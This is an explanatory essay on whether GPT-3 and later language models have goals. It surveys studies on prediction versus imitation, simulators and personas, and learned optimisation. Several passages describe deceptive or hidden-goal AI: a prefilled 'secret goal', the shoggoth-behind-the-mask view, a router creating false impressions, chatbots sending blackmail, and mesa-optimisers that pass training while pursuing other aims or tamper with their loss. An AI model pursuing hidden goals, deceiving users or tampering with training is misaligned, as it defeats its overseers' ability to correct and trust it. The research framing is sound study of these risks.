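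Christiano also doubts that the difficulty of doing a task perfectly means much for a model that is nowhere near perfect at it. He imagines a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in that sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a player who ignores the encrypted message still wins a third of the time, so training a program to play that well is no great achievement.

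Jan Kulveit, another researcher, objects that human brains also put much of their effort into predicting, in their case sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. He thinks what matters is how a system uses its limited resources. A loss function may reward predicting lottery numbers, but no sensible system would put effort into that. Some human mistakes are random, so nobody can predict them, but others are systematic. The most efficient way to predict a systematic mistake is often to go through the process that produces it. If so, a model of limited size would do a good deal of imitating, and the contrast between predicting and imitating in Yudkowsky's title is less sharp than it sounds.

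A commenter called titotal imagined training a very advanced GPT on every chess game humans have played. To predict the world champion's moves, it would need a brilliant understanding of chess, but it would be learning to play like the champion, and Stockfish, a program built to win, would easily beat it. Tom Shlomi replied that many texts give the outcome before the events. If the games in the training data begin by naming the winner, a good enough predictor might play better than any human when given a prompt that names white as the winner. Titotal doubted this and thought the result would still be a pattern drawn from human games. Both agree, though, that how a predictor plays depends on what sort of game the prompt makes likely, so it could understand more chess than it shows.

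A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called it a motte-and-bailey, meaning that it advances a bold claim but defends a modest one. The title and last line make a claim about what GPTs are, but the examples only establish what their training task is. Others defended the essay as making only the narrower claim that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. That claim is right, and most of the critics accept it. But the reviewer's complaint is the one that matters for GPT-3's goal, because a network can keep getting better at a task without having that task as its goal.

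### Humans and models on the same task

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared humans with language models on the task the models are trained to do. Sixty people played a website game in which they went through a random passage from the web, guessing each token before seeing the right answer. They averaged 29% correct across 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 got 56% on the same data. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has about a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, beat every player.

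Practice didn't help much. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took around five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%. People may have scored lower because they weren't used to tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably.

GPT-3 was trained to give probabilities, though, not to name one token. People can't write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so a second experiment estimated their probabilities indirectly. The site showed people a passage and two candidate tokens, one real and one from a small model, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. Each answer gives the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, and enough of these ratios give an estimate for the real token. For example, the passage "the kettle began to" continues with "whistle". If someone thinks "boil" is 2.5 times as likely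 as "whistle", and all the other tokens together are 1.5 times as likely, the total is 1 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 5, so this person gives "whistle" a probability of one fifth. The researchers collected 1,640 comparisons from 54 people. The estimate is rough because they had to assume that everyone would give the same probabilities for a given passage. People again did worse than fairly small models.

According to an earlier, widely cited figure, people were well ahead of GPT-3 at next-token prediction. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the figure to a study in which people had only rated sentences for how human they sounded. The study then extrapolated people's prediction score from much weaker models.

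A model can beat every human at next-token prediction and still be much less capable than a human. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay explains this well with the sentence "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A person cares about the next word, which tests knowledge of geography. The loss gives "rainy" and "capital" as much weight as that word, and most tokens are like those two. Small models learn an enormous number of minor regularities that people don't bother to learn. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that models store more general knowledge than people do, and that a good next-token predictor may still be poor at planning.

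GPT-3 was better than people at predicting the next token but worse than them at most of the tasks they wanted it to do. This result fits the view that GPT-3 is for prediction, but skill at a task doesn't show that a system has that task as its goal. A pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic, and few people would say it is trying to do arithmetic.

### Misconceptions, buggy code and ciphers

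If a model tends towards plausible text, its mistakes should tend towards things people often write. Researchers tested this on several models between 2021 and 2024. All of these models are old now, but the results are still the best direct evidence about this view.

Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. They were looking for imitative falsehoods, their term for false answers that are likely in the training text. The multiplication mistake isn't one of these. A model that learns its training text better should make fewer mistakes of that kind but produce more imitative falsehoods.

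For most of the experiment, the researchers put some ordinary trivia questions and answers in the prompt, took the model's most probable token at each step, and judged the answers themselves. The full-sized GPT-3 did best when given a prompt that encouraged truthfulness. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, while a person with internet access was truthful on 94% of a sample of 250. Larger models generally did worse, and the largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than one a sixtieth of its size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave the uninformative answer that you smash a mirror. A larger version said the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, and the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck.

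There are two reasons to be careful with the trend. The researchers discarded questions that the full-sized GPT-3 consistently got right, which was bound to lower that model's score. They also counted "No comment" as truthful, so a small model could score well by saying little. Neither reason fully explains the trend. GPT-2 and the GPT-Neo/J models showed it too, although the researchers hadn't used them to select questions. Larger models did better on control questions with the same form but no misconception. And in a multiple-choice version, which doesn't allow evasive answers, larger models still did worse.

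The results are much weaker evidence that GPT-3 had learned the right answers and didn't give them. At best, only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. Changing the prompt changed how often GPT-3 was truthful, but had no significant effect on how often it was both truthful and informative. If GPT-3 had learned the correct answers but gave misconceptions because they were more plausible, a prompt that encouraged truthfulness should have brought out some of those correct answers. Instead, it mostly produced true but uninformative ones. Lin and colleagues later added results for newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had post-trained to follow instructions. The newer models did better but remained far behind the human.

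Code provides a clearer case of unused ability. In 2021, OpenAI introduced Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that it had trained further on computer code. OpenAI's researchers found that when the code in the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex continued with worse code than it was able to write. We know the model had the ability because the same weights produced better code from a better prompt. This behavior serves users badly, since someone with buggy code probably wants help more than anyone. But it makes sense as prediction, because programmers who have made several mistakes in a file tend to make more.

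The third test was whether the tendency toward likely text affects tasks unrelated to likelihood. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) start from the biological idea that knowing what problem an animal evolved to solve helps predict its strengths and weaknesses. Clark's nutcrackers, for example, store thousands of seeds and have to find them months later, and they do better on spatial memory tests than related birds that store fewer. The researchers treat next-word prediction as the problem that language models "evolved" to solve and call it the system's goal, although they don't expect it to explain everything.

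"Embers of Autoregression" reports tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which have a single right answer that follows from a simple rule. One task was decoding a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along in the alphabet. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sequence of words and 13% when it was an unlikely one. When reversing a list of words, it got 97% right if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't. It counted a list of 30 letters correctly but also answered 30 for a list of 29, a number that people write less often than 30.

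GPT-4 also did better on more common tasks. It could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the answer wrong when it had to multiply by 7/5 and add 31. It correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a cipher with a shift of 13, but with a shift of 12 it decoded the same sentence as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." A shift of 13 is over a hundred times more common on the internet than a shift of 12.

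That last answer looks like a model choosing plausible text over the right answer, but it may come from a model that is just bad at decoding. Someone reading a smudged letter fills in the gaps with likely words, so they read ordinary letters most accurately, even though they are trying to read what is there. If GPT-4's decoding was unreliable, favoring likely sentences would have been a sensible way to improve its accuracy on average. The effect of likelihood is real, but it doesn't settle whether GPT-4 was aiming at likely text or using likelihood to compensate for poor decoding.

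GPT-4 had also been through post-training, which McCoy and colleagues left out of their analysis because the prediction phase is much longer. Their follow-up, *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), examined a bigger change in training. It tested o1-preview, which OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to reason through problems before answering. They found that o1-preview did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to reason for longer when the answer was unlikely.

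The effect of rare tasks had almost disappeared. For example, o1-preview got 100% on acronyms made from the first letters of words and 99.9% on acronyms made from the second letters. The effect came back when the researchers made the tasks harder, by asking for lists in reverse alphabetical order in which every word began with "i", or by combining the rare cipher with unlikely messages. So training for correct answers had removed much of the bias toward likely text, but some remained in the autumn of 2024. Reasoning models have improved a great deal since then, so these numbers don't show how well current ones decode ciphers.

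### Able to, but not trying to

People often sum up results like these by saying that the model can do the task but isn't trying to, which treats capability and goal as separate things. In the Codex case, the good code shows what the model can do, and the worse code is supposed to show what it is trying to do. If capability and goal were the same thing, the worse code would show only that the model was less capable.

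A useful test for the cause of a mistake by GPT-3, proposed soon after the model came out, is whether a better predictor would make the same one. If so, the problem is that prediction isn't what the user wanted; otherwise, the mistake comes from a lack of capability.

By this test, 14812 was a failure of capability, because a better predictor would multiply correctly. The buggy code was a failure of goals, because a better predictor would be even better at detecting that the programmer is careless. The apocalypse sentence was also a failure of capability. On web pages that print a coded message and then its solution, the solution is nearly always right, so a perfect predictor would decode perfectly. *Embers of Autoregression* is therefore evidence more about how prediction shaped these models' skills than about their goals.

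GPT-3's answer that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck is harder to classify. People often write this, but the prompt began with a series of sensible answers to trivia questions, and a better predictor might predict that whoever wrote them wouldn't believe in the superstition. If so, larger models could eventually have become more truthful on such questions without any change in goal.

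The distinction doesn't really undermine the claim that training gave GPT-3 its goal and its abilities together, because the same training can produce two separate things. Someone who holds the plausible-text view can also say that Codex had no unused ability, since it was good at predicting both careful and careless programmers and did its best in both cases. The ability was then unused only from the user's point of view. That is consistent, but "capability" then has to refer to two things: skill at prediction, which GPT-3 always used, and skill at tasks such as arithmetic or programming, which it used when the text required it.

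### Whether prediction is only the job

A more basic objection is that prediction explains how a model came about, not what it is like inside. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander (2026) argues that people who say AIs don't really think because they are just next-token predictors confuse these two levels. Evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can even use his evolved brain to choose celibacy.

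Alexander thinks how the brain learns is a closer parallel. According to a theory called predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts what the senses will report next and adjusts itself when it is wrong. A child learns to add partly because addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Yet people who add don't feel that they are predicting anything; they follow steps such as carrying the one. In the same way, he argues, next-token prediction built the machinery inside a language model, but the steps that machinery carries out need not be predictions themselves.

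Alexander's example comes from researchers at Anthropic who studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. They found that the network represents its position in the line as a point on a curve that winds through six dimensions, and compares this with the length of the line by rotating the curve. That procedure doesn't look like consulting a table of which token usually comes next. The example is a little awkward for Alexander, because a line break is a token and the mechanism exists to predict it. But it supports his point that a system can serve prediction without containing any thought about prediction.

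The comparison with evolution works less well for GPT-3 than for people. People often act against reproduction, for example by using contraception or joining monasteries. Nobody has found GPT-3 doing anything so clearly at odds with prediction. Its failures were mostly bad predictions, or good predictions that the user didn't want. It also had few opportunities to act against prediction, since every prompt was a text to continue. The claim that a broken mirror brings seven years of bad luck doesn't show whether a network aims at good predictions or merely has the habits of a good predictor, because both kinds of network would produce it.

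## The view that only the characters it writes have goals

If someone gave GPT-3 the start of a sales pitch, it wrote the words of a salesman who wanted to make a sale. Some people think only characters like this salesman have goals. On this view, he has a goal in the way a character in a novel does, and the network that produces his words has none, not even the goal of predicting well.

A pseudonymous writer called janus set out this view in 2022, after many hours of writing with GPT-3. Janus compares the trained model to the laws of physics, which determine how a person, a rock and a storm change from one moment to the next but don't have the person's goals. Similarly, the model determines how a text continues from one token to the next, whether the text is a saint's prayer, a fraud's email or a weather report. Janus calls the model a simulator and the things that develop in its text simulacra.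 Some simulacra are characters with aims and opinions, and others, such as a storm, have no aims.

Janus thinks people who judge what GPT-3 believes or can do from its answer to one prompt are making the same mistake as someone who concludes that the laws of physics are bad at algebra because one student failed an exam. Other students pass the same exam under the same laws.

Janus's reasons for not attributing the characters' goals to GPT-3 come mostly from watching it write. GPT-3 would write for a character's enemy as readily as for the character. It might abandon an ambitious villain because the scene changed, or have him fail through overconfidence because stories often go that way. Janus sums this up as the "prediction orthogonality thesis", according to which a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own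 power. A more capable model can therefore still write incompetent characters. The thesis follows from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis if agents are predictable in principle.

### Two letters from one model

Suppose a town is deciding whether to build a bypass, and someone gives a base model two unfinished letters to the local newspaper. One is from a High Street shopkeeper who fears losing passing trade, and the other is from a commuter who sits in traffic on that street every day. Both letters break off at "I urge the council to vote". The model might give "against" a probability of 0.9 in the shopkeeper's letter and 0.1 in the commuter's. If it continues the letters, the shopkeeper will probably complain about empty premises and the commuter about fumes.

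The model uses the same weights for both letters, and for each it makes the prediction that would lower the loss on letters of that kind. The two writers want opposite things, and neither wants to predict text.

The example also suggests a test. If the model itself wanted the bypass, its letters from shopkeepers should oppose it less than real ones do, and its letters from commuters should support it more. If they don't, the model probably has no preference about the bypass, though it could still have a goal unrelated to bypasses.

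Some experienced users describe GPT-3 as an agent that cares only about playing roles, and such an agent would write both letters faithfully. Janus regards this agent as an unnecessary assumption, like supposing there is a being who cares only that matter obeys the laws of physics. An agent that valued accurate prediction would probably also steer toward text that is easy to predict, but GPT-3's training never rewarded such steering.

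### How a predictor works out who is writing

Often the prompt doesn't settle who is speaking, and the model has to spread its bets. If w stands for a possible writer, the ideal prediction is

p(next token | context) = Σ p(w | context) × p(next token | w, context)

where the sum runs over all possible writers. Suppose 60% of letters about the bypass come from shopkeepers and 40% from commuters. Before a letter gives any hint of its author, "against" should get 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. Then the writer mentions "my customers", a phrase ten times as common in shopkeepers' letters. The probability of a shopkeeper rises to about 0.94, and that of "against" to 0.85. A network trained on next-token prediction never sees this formula, but its loss falls as its predictions get closer to the formula's.

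In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a language model predicting text sometimes forms a partial and approximate representation of what the writer believes, wants and intends. He also argues that this representation affects what the model writes, much as a person's intentions affect what the person says.

He demonstrates this with an imaginary encyclopedia in which each article has a single author. Some authors believe the statements in set A, others believe those in set B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, contradictions included. Andreas trained a small network to predict 10,000 such articles, with no labels to indicate the type of author:

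- Of the articles the trained network wrote, 31% fitted an A author, 33% a B author, and 36% only an author who believed everything.
- From the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article, a simple classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time.
- When he set the network's starting state to the average for A articles, it wrote A statements 89% of the time.

The network as a whole has no consistent opinion, since the articles it writes contradict one another. Andreas concludes that we shouldn't expect such a model to have beliefs of its own, only to represent the beliefs of the authors it imitates.

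Real text is messier, but he describes a similar result from an earlier experiment. Researchers trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit in the network turned out to distinguish positive from negative reviews with 92% accuracy. The researchers could make the network write praise or complaints by holding that unit at a high or low value.

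Andreas also gives examples from text-davinci-002, a post-trained relative of GPT-3. The model wrote that Pat, a physicist, expects a bowling ball and a leaf to fall at the same rate in a vacuum. When the prompt said instead that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first. But it also wrote of someone who "never ate grilled cheese before my mother died", even though their mother always made it for them in childhood. No coherent person would write that, so a character's beliefs and goals can't always explain the output.

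His evidence about goals is weaker than his evidence about beliefs. It comes from TruthfulQA, where a model answered truthfully about 38% of the time with a standard prompt but less than 20% of the time when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith made it more truthful. This looks like a change in what the speaker wants, but GPT-3's extra true answers were mostly uninformative, so its professor was cautious rather than well informed.

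### Role play with nobody behind it

Early chatbots often consisted of a base model and a hidden prompt that introduced a helpful assistant and gave some sample dialogue. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe such a chatbot as playing the role that the prompt sets up. The role can change during the conversation, because the conversation is added to the prompt. The training text contains many rejected lovers and many machines that turn on people to protect themselves, so a user can accidentally lead a chatbot into either role.

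A language model doesn't have to settle on a character before it starts writing, whereas an actor usually knows the part before the play begins. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions, in which a person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot told to think of an object doesn't choose one unless it writes the choice down somewhere. It only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it may name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. Similarly, a character is open at first and becomes more definite as the text goes on.

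This is good evidence that the chatbot had no secret object. It is weaker evidence that there is no player, since a player who cared only about consistent answers could behave in the same way. Shanahan and colleagues nevertheless hold that a base model has no beliefs, preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". They say that a user who provokes a chatbot into making threats has shown that the model can produce an unpleasant character, but has not exposed its real self. They admit that the distinction matters much less in practice once a chatbot can use tools such as email, since a character that only plays at blackmail can still send the message.

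### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic have extended this view to assistants that have been through post-training. According to their persona selection model, a language model learns in pre-training to simulate many characters, based on the real people, fictional figures and AI systems in its training text. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. On this view, people should predict what an AI assistant will do by asking what the Assistant is like, as they would with a character in a story.

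In one example, Marks and colleagues wrote the start of Claude Opus 4's reasoning, with words about being careful not to reveal a secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips". The researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training encouraged this goal. The model more likely borrowed it from the many stories about a paperclip-making AI.

They leave open whether anything besides the characters has goals, and describe two opposed views. In one, the network is a shoggoth, an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask. It plays the Assistant to serve its own goals, which people might not be able to understand. An actor who wanted better pay could have Hamlet make a speech about actors' wages, and the shoggoth could similarly change how the Assistant behaves to suit its own goals. In extreme circumstances, it might stop playing the Assistant altogether.

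In the other view, the network is a neutral engine, like an operating system, that runs a simulation containing the Assistant. It predicts what the Assistant would do and has no goals of its own. Post-training may modify the engine, for example by adding a filter for sexual content, but all goal-directed behaviour still comes from the characters. If this view is right, making an assistant safe means giving the Assistant good intentions, whereas if the shoggoth view is right, the system could be dangerous even with an entirely well-meaning Assistant.

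There are possibilities in between. Suppose a model can write Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to make Alice lie, or it might learn to use Bob for questions about the Olympics and Alice for everything else. Bob doesn't know about the 2024 Olympics, so no character deceives anyone, but the user still gets a false impression. Marks and colleagues call the mechanism that switches between characters a router. It can serve an aim that none of the characters has, although Marks and colleagues expect it to be simple and its aim to be fairly predictable from the training.

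An experiment with coin tosses works like the test for a preference about the bypass. The researchers wrote a message as if from a user, in which heads meant solving a harmless problem about dice and tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message broke off just as the coin landed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, half of which assigned the preferred task to tails, it leaned toward the side that led to the task it preferred. The base model it came from typically gave each side about 50%.

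So post-training had given the model a preference that affected text outside the Assistant's lines. On the shoggoth picture, this preference is the network's own. On the engine picture, some of the Assistant's traits have spread to everything the network writes. The network may also have learned to tell stories in which things go the Assistant's way. Marks and colleagues don't think the experiment settles the matter. They also found that when Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. A network with firm goals of its own would presumably have shown more of them in that text.

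The base model's result is the relevant one for GPT-3. A neutral engine would be expected to give this result, but it shows only that one much later base model had no preference between these particular tasks. Marks and colleagues mention, but set aside, the more extreme idea that a base model is already an agent that uses its predictions to pursue its own goals.

### Looking for characters inside the network

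If post-training selects a character that already exists, something like that character should be detectable in the base model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in openly available models. They began with post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five instructions for each role. For each role, they averaged the network's internal activity over the answers that stayed in the role. Each average is a list of numbers that can be treated as coordinates, so the roles can be compared by their positions.

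Only 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles. The most important direction ran from characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and it was very similar in all three models. When a model answered as itself, its activity was near the consultants' end of this direction. The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the direction from the average role to this default assistant.

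Lu and colleagues also ran two experiments on base models. In the first, they fed the role-playing answers to the base version of Gemma 2 27B and found nearly the same main directions. In the second, they took the axis from post-trained models and pushed the activity of two base models, Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, along it while the models completed openings such as "My job is to". They collected 400 completions for each opening and strength of push. When they pushed toward the assistant's end, the speakers were more often therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less often described a religious or spiritual purpose.

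The pushing experiment is more informative than the base model's similar map. The map might show only that the model could tell characters apart when reading, whereas the push changed which character it wrote and what purpose that character claimed to have. This suggests that the Assistant grew out of helpful human characters learned in pre-training, but it doesn't show that the network contains nothing but characters. In ordinary chat answers from the post-trained models, the directions on the map accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activity, and Lu and colleagues think the rest probably reflects content and grammar. None of their models was a frontier model, and all were much newer than GPT-3.

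### Is a simulator anything more than a predictor?

Critics complain that "simulation" is just a grander word for "prediction". Saying that a model simulated a person who would write a certain sentence does little to explain why the model wrote it. Janus has largely conceded that the essay's main points are obvious. Its defenders value it for giving people separate words for the model and the character. If GPT-3 writes a character who wants to leave their husband, people can then attribute that desire to the character and not to the neural network.

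The persona selection model faces a sharper version of this complaint. One reader argued that its supporters could have explained the opposite of most of their results just as easily. The objection has some force, because nearly any behaviour fits some character, but it doesn't apply to every result. Training a model to use archaic bird names also led it to say that the United States has 38 states, as if it were still the nineteenth century, and it is hard to see how the opposite result would have supported the theory.

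A more serious objection is that a predictor need not work like the thing it predicts, just as a tide table doesn't work like the sea. A network might predict an angry letter by a method that has nothing in common with being angry or wanting revenge. Yudkowsky also argues that predicting a writer can take more skill than writing does. Defenders answer that they are describing how the text changes. The network supplies the rule for adding each token, and applying that rule repeatedly is a simulation. They don't claim that the network contains a working copy of the writer's mind. Shanahan and colleagues also decline to say whether the network represents characters internally.

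This reply defends the word "simulator", but it weakens the claim that only characters have goals, because a description of how the text develops is compatible with almost anything inside the network, including a goal. The comparison with physics doesn't help, because we could in principle examine GPT-3's weights and might find something that pursues an aim. Janus's account assumes that the trained network does what its loss rewards. The evidence from inside networks makes the view more plausible than the analogy alone does, but it comes from a few models and a few kinds of trait.

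Another objection is that enough reinforcement learning after pretraining might give a language model goals that belong to no character. Networks that started from random weights have learned superhuman chess by reinforcement learning alone, without any human games. Their drive to win can't belong to a character from human writing, because they weren't trained on any.

Marks and colleagues accept that this could happen, but give two reasons why it may not have happened yet. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities the model already has, though the evidence is mixed. And since the network can already write agents with many different goals, it is probably easier for training to adapt one of them than to build a new agent from scratch. They compare this to evolution making wings, flippers and hands from the same bones. Post-training grew substantially during 2025, and they had no sense that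 their theory predicted behaviour any less well by the end of the year, though this is an impression from working with the models, not a measurement. They expect further growth to create more opportunities for other goals to form.

The distinction between the two outcomes may blur. In a discussion of the theory, one forecaster suggested that long reinforcement learning would keep the Assistant but distort it until it no longer resembled anyone in the training text. Such a system would still have developed from a character, but knowing about human characters would help little in predicting its behavior.

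### What this would mean for GPT-3

GPT-3 had no such later training, so it is the easiest case for this view. If the view is right, GPT-3 had no fixed goal of its own. Training taught it to write characters with many different goals, drawn from the people who wrote its training text, and the prompt brought out one or more of them. On this view, even "tries to produce plausible text" describes the rule by which the text developed, not a goal that anyone involved had.

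How well GPT-3 did a task also depended on which character it was writing. Janus lists several cases in which people got much better results from GPT-3 by changing only the prompt. Its accuracy at sorting lists increased by 400% when the prompt presented the task as Python code. Changing the order of the examples in a prompt could raise a test score by as much as 30%. Since nobody can try every prompt, a low score may mean only that the tester hasn't found one that makes GPT-3 write a character who can do the task.

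GPT-3's characters were still limited by its own abilities. For example, it could not multiply large numbers reliably, so its characters couldn't either. Telling GPT-3 that the speaker was a superintelligent machine could not make it produce superhuman plans. It would most likely have written what people imagine such a machine would say.

A character's goals are harder to separate from its abilities than they look. A few words of prompt can turn the shopkeeper into the commuter, but in human writing goals and abilities often go together. A quack differs from a good doctor in both what he wants and what he knows, and a model that has learned to write both characters will tend to change goals and knowledge together. A prompt that asked GPT-3 for an honest speaker could therefore also change the speaker's competence, and a prompt full of crank theories could lower the quality of the answers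 even if the user wanted only a change of tone.

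## The view that the training objective does not reveal the model's goal

People who say that GPT-3 aims at plausible text, and people who say that only its characters have aims, both assume that the trained network does roughly what its loss rewarded. Others question this assumption. The loss explains how OpenAI arrived at GPT-3's weights, but a network with those weights might pursue something other than what the loss rewarded, or nothing, and the difference might not show until it received input unlike its training data.

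### What training optimises and what the network optimises

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, a year before GPT-3 came out. They distinguish what someone optimised a system to do from whatever the system itself optimises for. A designer shaped the cap of a water bottle to keep water in, and it does, but the cap doesn't search for ways to do so. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. This is much stricter than Garfinkel's definition of having a goal, and we can't tell whether a system meets it just by watching its behaviour.

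Training is a search of this kind, through possible weights. It may sometimes find weights that make the network carry out a search of its own, which Hubinger and colleagues call mesa-optimisation. The network then has a learned goal. In slightly simplified notation, they relate it to the training objective like this:

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_training(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_learned(π | θ)]

Training picks the weights θ whose behaviour scores best on the training objective, and the network picks the behaviour π that scores best on its learned goal. Training scores only the behaviour, so two learned goals that lead to the same behaviour get the same score.

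For example, suppose pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and an agent gets a reward whenever the lamp comes on. An agent that values light and one that values pressing the button will both press it as often as they can. An observer can tell from the delay that the reward comes from the lamp. But both agents earn the same reward, so training does not favor the one that values light.

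Was GPT-3 an optimiser in this sense? Hubinger and colleagues offer a rough model of when training would favour one. Let P be the total amount of optimisation that training does, and N the number of kinds of situation that each need a different response. Let x be the amount of searching the network does when it runs, and f(x) the part of P that goes into building a network able to search that much. The optimisation that benefits each situation is then

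(P − f(x))/N + x

Training has to divide its tuning among all N kinds of situation, but the network can apply all of its search to the one it is in. Adding search is worthwhile as long as the tuning needed for one more unit of it, f′(x), is less than N. If that unit takes 1,000 units of tuning, it is worth adding for a million kinds of situation but not for a hundred.

GPT-3's training text was extremely varied, which favours a network that searches for ways to reach a goal. People wrote the text, which also favours search, because a network that can work out how people pursue goals may be able to use the same machinery to pursue one itself. But GPT-3 did only a fixed amount of computing for each token, and Hubinger and colleagues expected tight limits on running time to favour ready-made habits. They also thought that when developers use far more computing to train a model than to run it,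 as they did with many models in 2019, the result is probably a collection of finely tuned rules of thumb. By this reasoning, GPT-3 may well have had no learned goal.

### What the feedback does

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, made a related argument about reinforcement learning in 2022. He described reward as a signal that changes the weights, making whatever the network was computing just before the reward more likely in similar situations. He argued that reward generally isn't the trained agent's goal, although textbooks often describe the agent as trying to maximise it.

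Suppose a robot gets a reward each time it puts rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen the parts of the network that recognise rubbish, reach for it and carry it to the bin. Early in training, the robot doesn't think about reward, so the updates can't strengthen such thoughts. If it later learns that pressing a certain button triggers the reward, it has no obvious motive to press it. It might even have a motive not to, since the rewards for pressing would train it to press the button instead of putting rubbish in the bin.

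The essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* similarly distinguishes the measure that guides learning from the states that an agent acts to bring about. It notes that after training, an agent continues to act but no longer learns. This was true of GPT-3 whenever anyone used it.

Turner was writing about reinforcement learning, but he thought much the same was true of a loss. His point is even clearer for GPT-3, which never received its loss as input. When GPT-3 was trained on a correct sum, for example, the update strengthened whatever had made the right answer more probable, such as carrying the 1. So we have no reason to think that GPT-3 wanted a low loss. The argument is much weaker against the claim that GPT-3 aimed at good predictions, since the updates could have strengthened such an aim.

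In 2025, Turner qualified his argument. He had not appreciated that a pre-trained model could already have thoughts about reward when reinforcement learning begins, and that later training might strengthen them. The qualification doesn't affect GPT-3, which had no reinforcement learning, but it may apply to the assistants that came after it.

### The comparison with evolution

Both arguments use the example of evolution, as Alexander's did. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but people mostly want other things, such as food and company.

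Hubinger and colleagues suggest why evolution did not produce humans who care only about spreading their genes. A child with that goal would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, which is much harder than disliking pain. Early humans also could not observe genes, so a brain that aimed to spread them would have needed a built-in theory of genetics. Desires that usually led to descendants took less of the brain to store and less thought to act on.

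*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website for a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, applies the same idea to language models. It holds that an AI trained to be very good at prediction is "not likely to care only about prediction" and would probably end up with strange pursuits of its own. For GPT-3, the counterpart of wanting food might be wanting grammatical sentences or consistent stories, because the text that comes next usually has these qualities.

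But the reasons humans want things other than reproduction apply less strongly to GPT-3. Most actions that affect reproduction do so years later, while GPT-3's training scored each prediction immediately. People couldn't see their genes, but GPT-3 had to predict the same kind of tokens it read. Hubinger and colleagues add that evolution could shape brains only indirectly, through DNA, while machine learning adjusts each weight directly. They treat the comparison only as "an evocative analogy" and a demonstration that such a mismatch can happen.

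*two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* avoids the comparison to evolution for a different reason. It argues that people, with a few exceptions such as suckling, aren't born with particular states to aim for but learn them from feedback during their lives. If so, training a network is more like childhood than like evolution. The essay still argues that we have to distinguish the feedback from the resulting wants to explain how people acquire them.

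### Goals that fit the same training text

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for two goals that produce the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. GPT-3's training leaves at least this much open:

| Possible learned goal | Where it would first show |
| --- | --- |
| None, only habits that add up to good predictions | Very unfamiliar text, where the habits would fail in unrelated ways |
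| Accurate probabilities for any text at all | Text written after training, where it would use every clue to the date |
| Text typical of the training sources | The same later text, which it would continue as if it were still 2019 |
| Accurate predictions over a whole document | Its own writing, which it could steer toward phrases that are easy to predict |
| A low loss, valued as a number | A chance to tamper with the training program |
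| Something unrelated, with good predictions as a way to get through training | Any situation in which it could tell that training was over |

A network whose goal was accurate prediction over a whole document would look ordinary in training, because it never continued its own output there. A network whose goal was to make the loss number itself low would also have been unable to reveal that goal, because GPT-3 could only output text.

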